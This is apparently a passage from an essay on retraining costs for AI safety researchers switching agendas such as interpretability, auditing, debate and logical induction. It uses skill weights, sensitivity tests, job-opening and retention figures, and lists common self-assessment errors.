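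People who have made the same move are a better guide to retraining time than how long people normally study the subject. They can report how long they needed before colleagues could use their work. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) calls it questionable to measure a skill's complexity only by years of education and training.

### Testing the weights

Coding agents have made engineering skill less scarce, so an obvious test is to move half of engineering's weight to experiment design in every agenda.

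| Agenda | SAE specialist's output before | Output after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7.5 | 7.25 | – | – |
| Model auditing | 6.9 | 6.65 | 8% | 8% |
| Debate | 4.7 | 4.45 | 37% | 39% |
| Logical induction | 2.8 | 2.8 | 63% | 61% |

The ranking holds, but the test is easy. Engineering has a weight of 0.25 in all three experimental agendas, so the change lowers each score by 0.25 points. The theorist's outputs don't change, because the theorist has equal scores in engineering and experiment design.

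A harder test is how large an error in the weights would change the order. If only one agenda's weights are wrong, about a third of its total weight would have to move from the specialist's best skills to their worst before auditing scored as low as debate, or debate as low as logical induction. A reader can also vary all the weights at random in a spreadsheet. Neffke and colleagues randomly varied their own estimates 1,000 times. On average, 7.4% of occupation pairs changed category, and only 0.05% switched between the two opposite kinds of move described above.

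The specialist's scores can matter more than the weights. No change to a single score on the 0 to 10 scale would put debate ahead of auditing. But if the specialist's proof score were 5 instead of 2, logical induction would have an output of 5.2, just ahead of debate at 5.15. An AI agent might well supply that much skill on precisely stated theorems. Auditing's first place is therefore much more certain than the order of debate and logical induction, the two most distant moves.

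### Openings and the chance of staying

Suppose the specialist has an offer from a debate team, and would look for debate work anyway if the present job ended. Taking the offer now costs 2.2 months of output. Waiting costs nothing if the present job continues, which has probability p. If the job ends, the specialist loses the same 2.2 months plus the time spent searching, so on average

cost of waiting = (1 − p) × (2.2 + months of search)

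If one opening in five leads to an offer, the average search takes 60 months divided by the number of openings per year. The specialist should take the offer if p is below the level at which the two costs are equal:

| Debate openings per year | Average search | Take the offer if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 months | 85% |
| 10 | 6 months | 73% |
| 20 | 3 months | 58% |

A specialist who is 80% sure of keeping their current job should take the offer if there are five openings a year and turn it down if there are ten. This assumes that they produce nothing while searching and that the debate job is secure. If they could find another interpretability job just as quickly, the case for waiting would be stronger.

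More openings also give people a choice. If the specialist had a second offer, to train debaters instead of proving theorems, taking it would cut their loss from 65% to 16%.

When openings are scarce, it can be reasonable for the theorist to accept a large initial loss of output. With two agent foundations openings a year and the same success rate, an unemployed theorist would search for 30 months on average. Joining a mixed debate team reduces output by 59% at first. If that gap closed evenly over two years, the theorist would lose about seven months of output, so waiting for a close match makes sense only if one is likely to appear within that time.

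Real figures for p are hard to find. According to Fortune (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic had retained 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. These figures are a starting point, but they measure the chance of staying with an employer, not with an agenda.

The figures also go out of date quickly. Fortune (2026) reported Zeki data showing that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Slower hiring would lower that ratio even if nobody became more likely to leave, so the ratio can't replace an estimate of p. A researcher should ask how long the team's funding lasts and whether its leaders still believe in the agenda.

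### What a researcher, a hiring lead and a funder should read from the table

Researchers should compare each loss in their own row with how much more they think the new work matters. At first, the interpretability specialist does more good in debate only if a unit of work there is worth at least 1.6 times as much as in interpretability. The threshold for logical induction is 2.7 times. If the debate gap closes within a year, the threshold for debate over two years falls to about 1.1. The specialist should also check whether anyone on the debate team can cover proof and protocol design.

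A hiring lead should compare the outputs in a column rather than the losses. For a mixed debate job, the specialist's output is 4.7 and the theorist's is 3.45. If the team already has people to train models and needs someone to prove theorems, the theorist's output is 6.45 and the specialist's is 2.6. The lead should therefore use weights for the vacancy rather than for the whole team. The outputs leave out the time colleagues will spend teaching the new recruit, so the lead should count that too.

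For funders, the months of lost output matter most. The specialist would average about 72% of their former output during the first six months in debate, and 81% over the full year. A funder who judged a retraining grant after six months would see only the weaker half of the year. Money alone may not remove the loss, since Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found the penalty for changing direction across different funding contexts and career stages. A few exceptional successes may not make up for it either, since Xiang and colleagues found that PhD students who had changed subject were no more likely than others to have exceptional publication or citation impact.

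Funders can also change the number of openings. In the example, paying for five more debate jobs a year would cut the average search from 12 months to six and make it safer for specialists to stay where they are until they have to move.

### Errors that would distort the estimate most

| Error | Estimate for the SAE specialist | Loss without the error | Loss with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one's own proof skill as 5 instead of 2 | Logical induction | 63% | 32% |
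| Leaving management out of a team lead's job | Model auditing | 34% | 8% |
| Using mixed weights for a job training debaters | Debate | 16% | 37% |
| Treating SAE training as the whole of model internals | Model auditing | 8% | 27% |
| Counting model internals twice | Debate | 37% | 41% |

The management example gives management skill a weight of 0.4, and the specialist scores 2 on it. Management jobs are common enough to matter. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) counted 349 leadership posts on the 80,000 Hours board, of which 52% had a management tag and 8.6% had a research tag.

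Treating a tool as a skill makes a move look worse than it is. If the specialist writes "SAE training" instead of "model internals", they may give themselves a 2 for probing and steering, which they do every week. The same mistake can lead newcomers to overrate themselves, since they may take a week with an SAE library as proof that they understand model internals.

Someone who lists probing and steering as separate skills, and gives each the full weight of model internals, counts model internals twice. Neffke and colleagues criticised Gathmann and Schönberg's list of 19 tasks for a similar reason, and combined their own survey questions into five broad skills. The effect is small in this example, but it grows with every near-duplicate on the list.

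Errors in self-scoring are the hardest to notice, because people who know little about a subject may not know what good work in it looks like. Ordinary references don't help much. One employer interviewed by MATS Research complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers suggested a standard form on which mentors would rate research taste, speed, communication and independence. A researcher can adapt this by asking someone on the new agenda to score two pieces of the researcher's work on the same scale as that team's own members. If the specialist's proof score comes back as 2 instead of 5, they should redo the calculation before applying.
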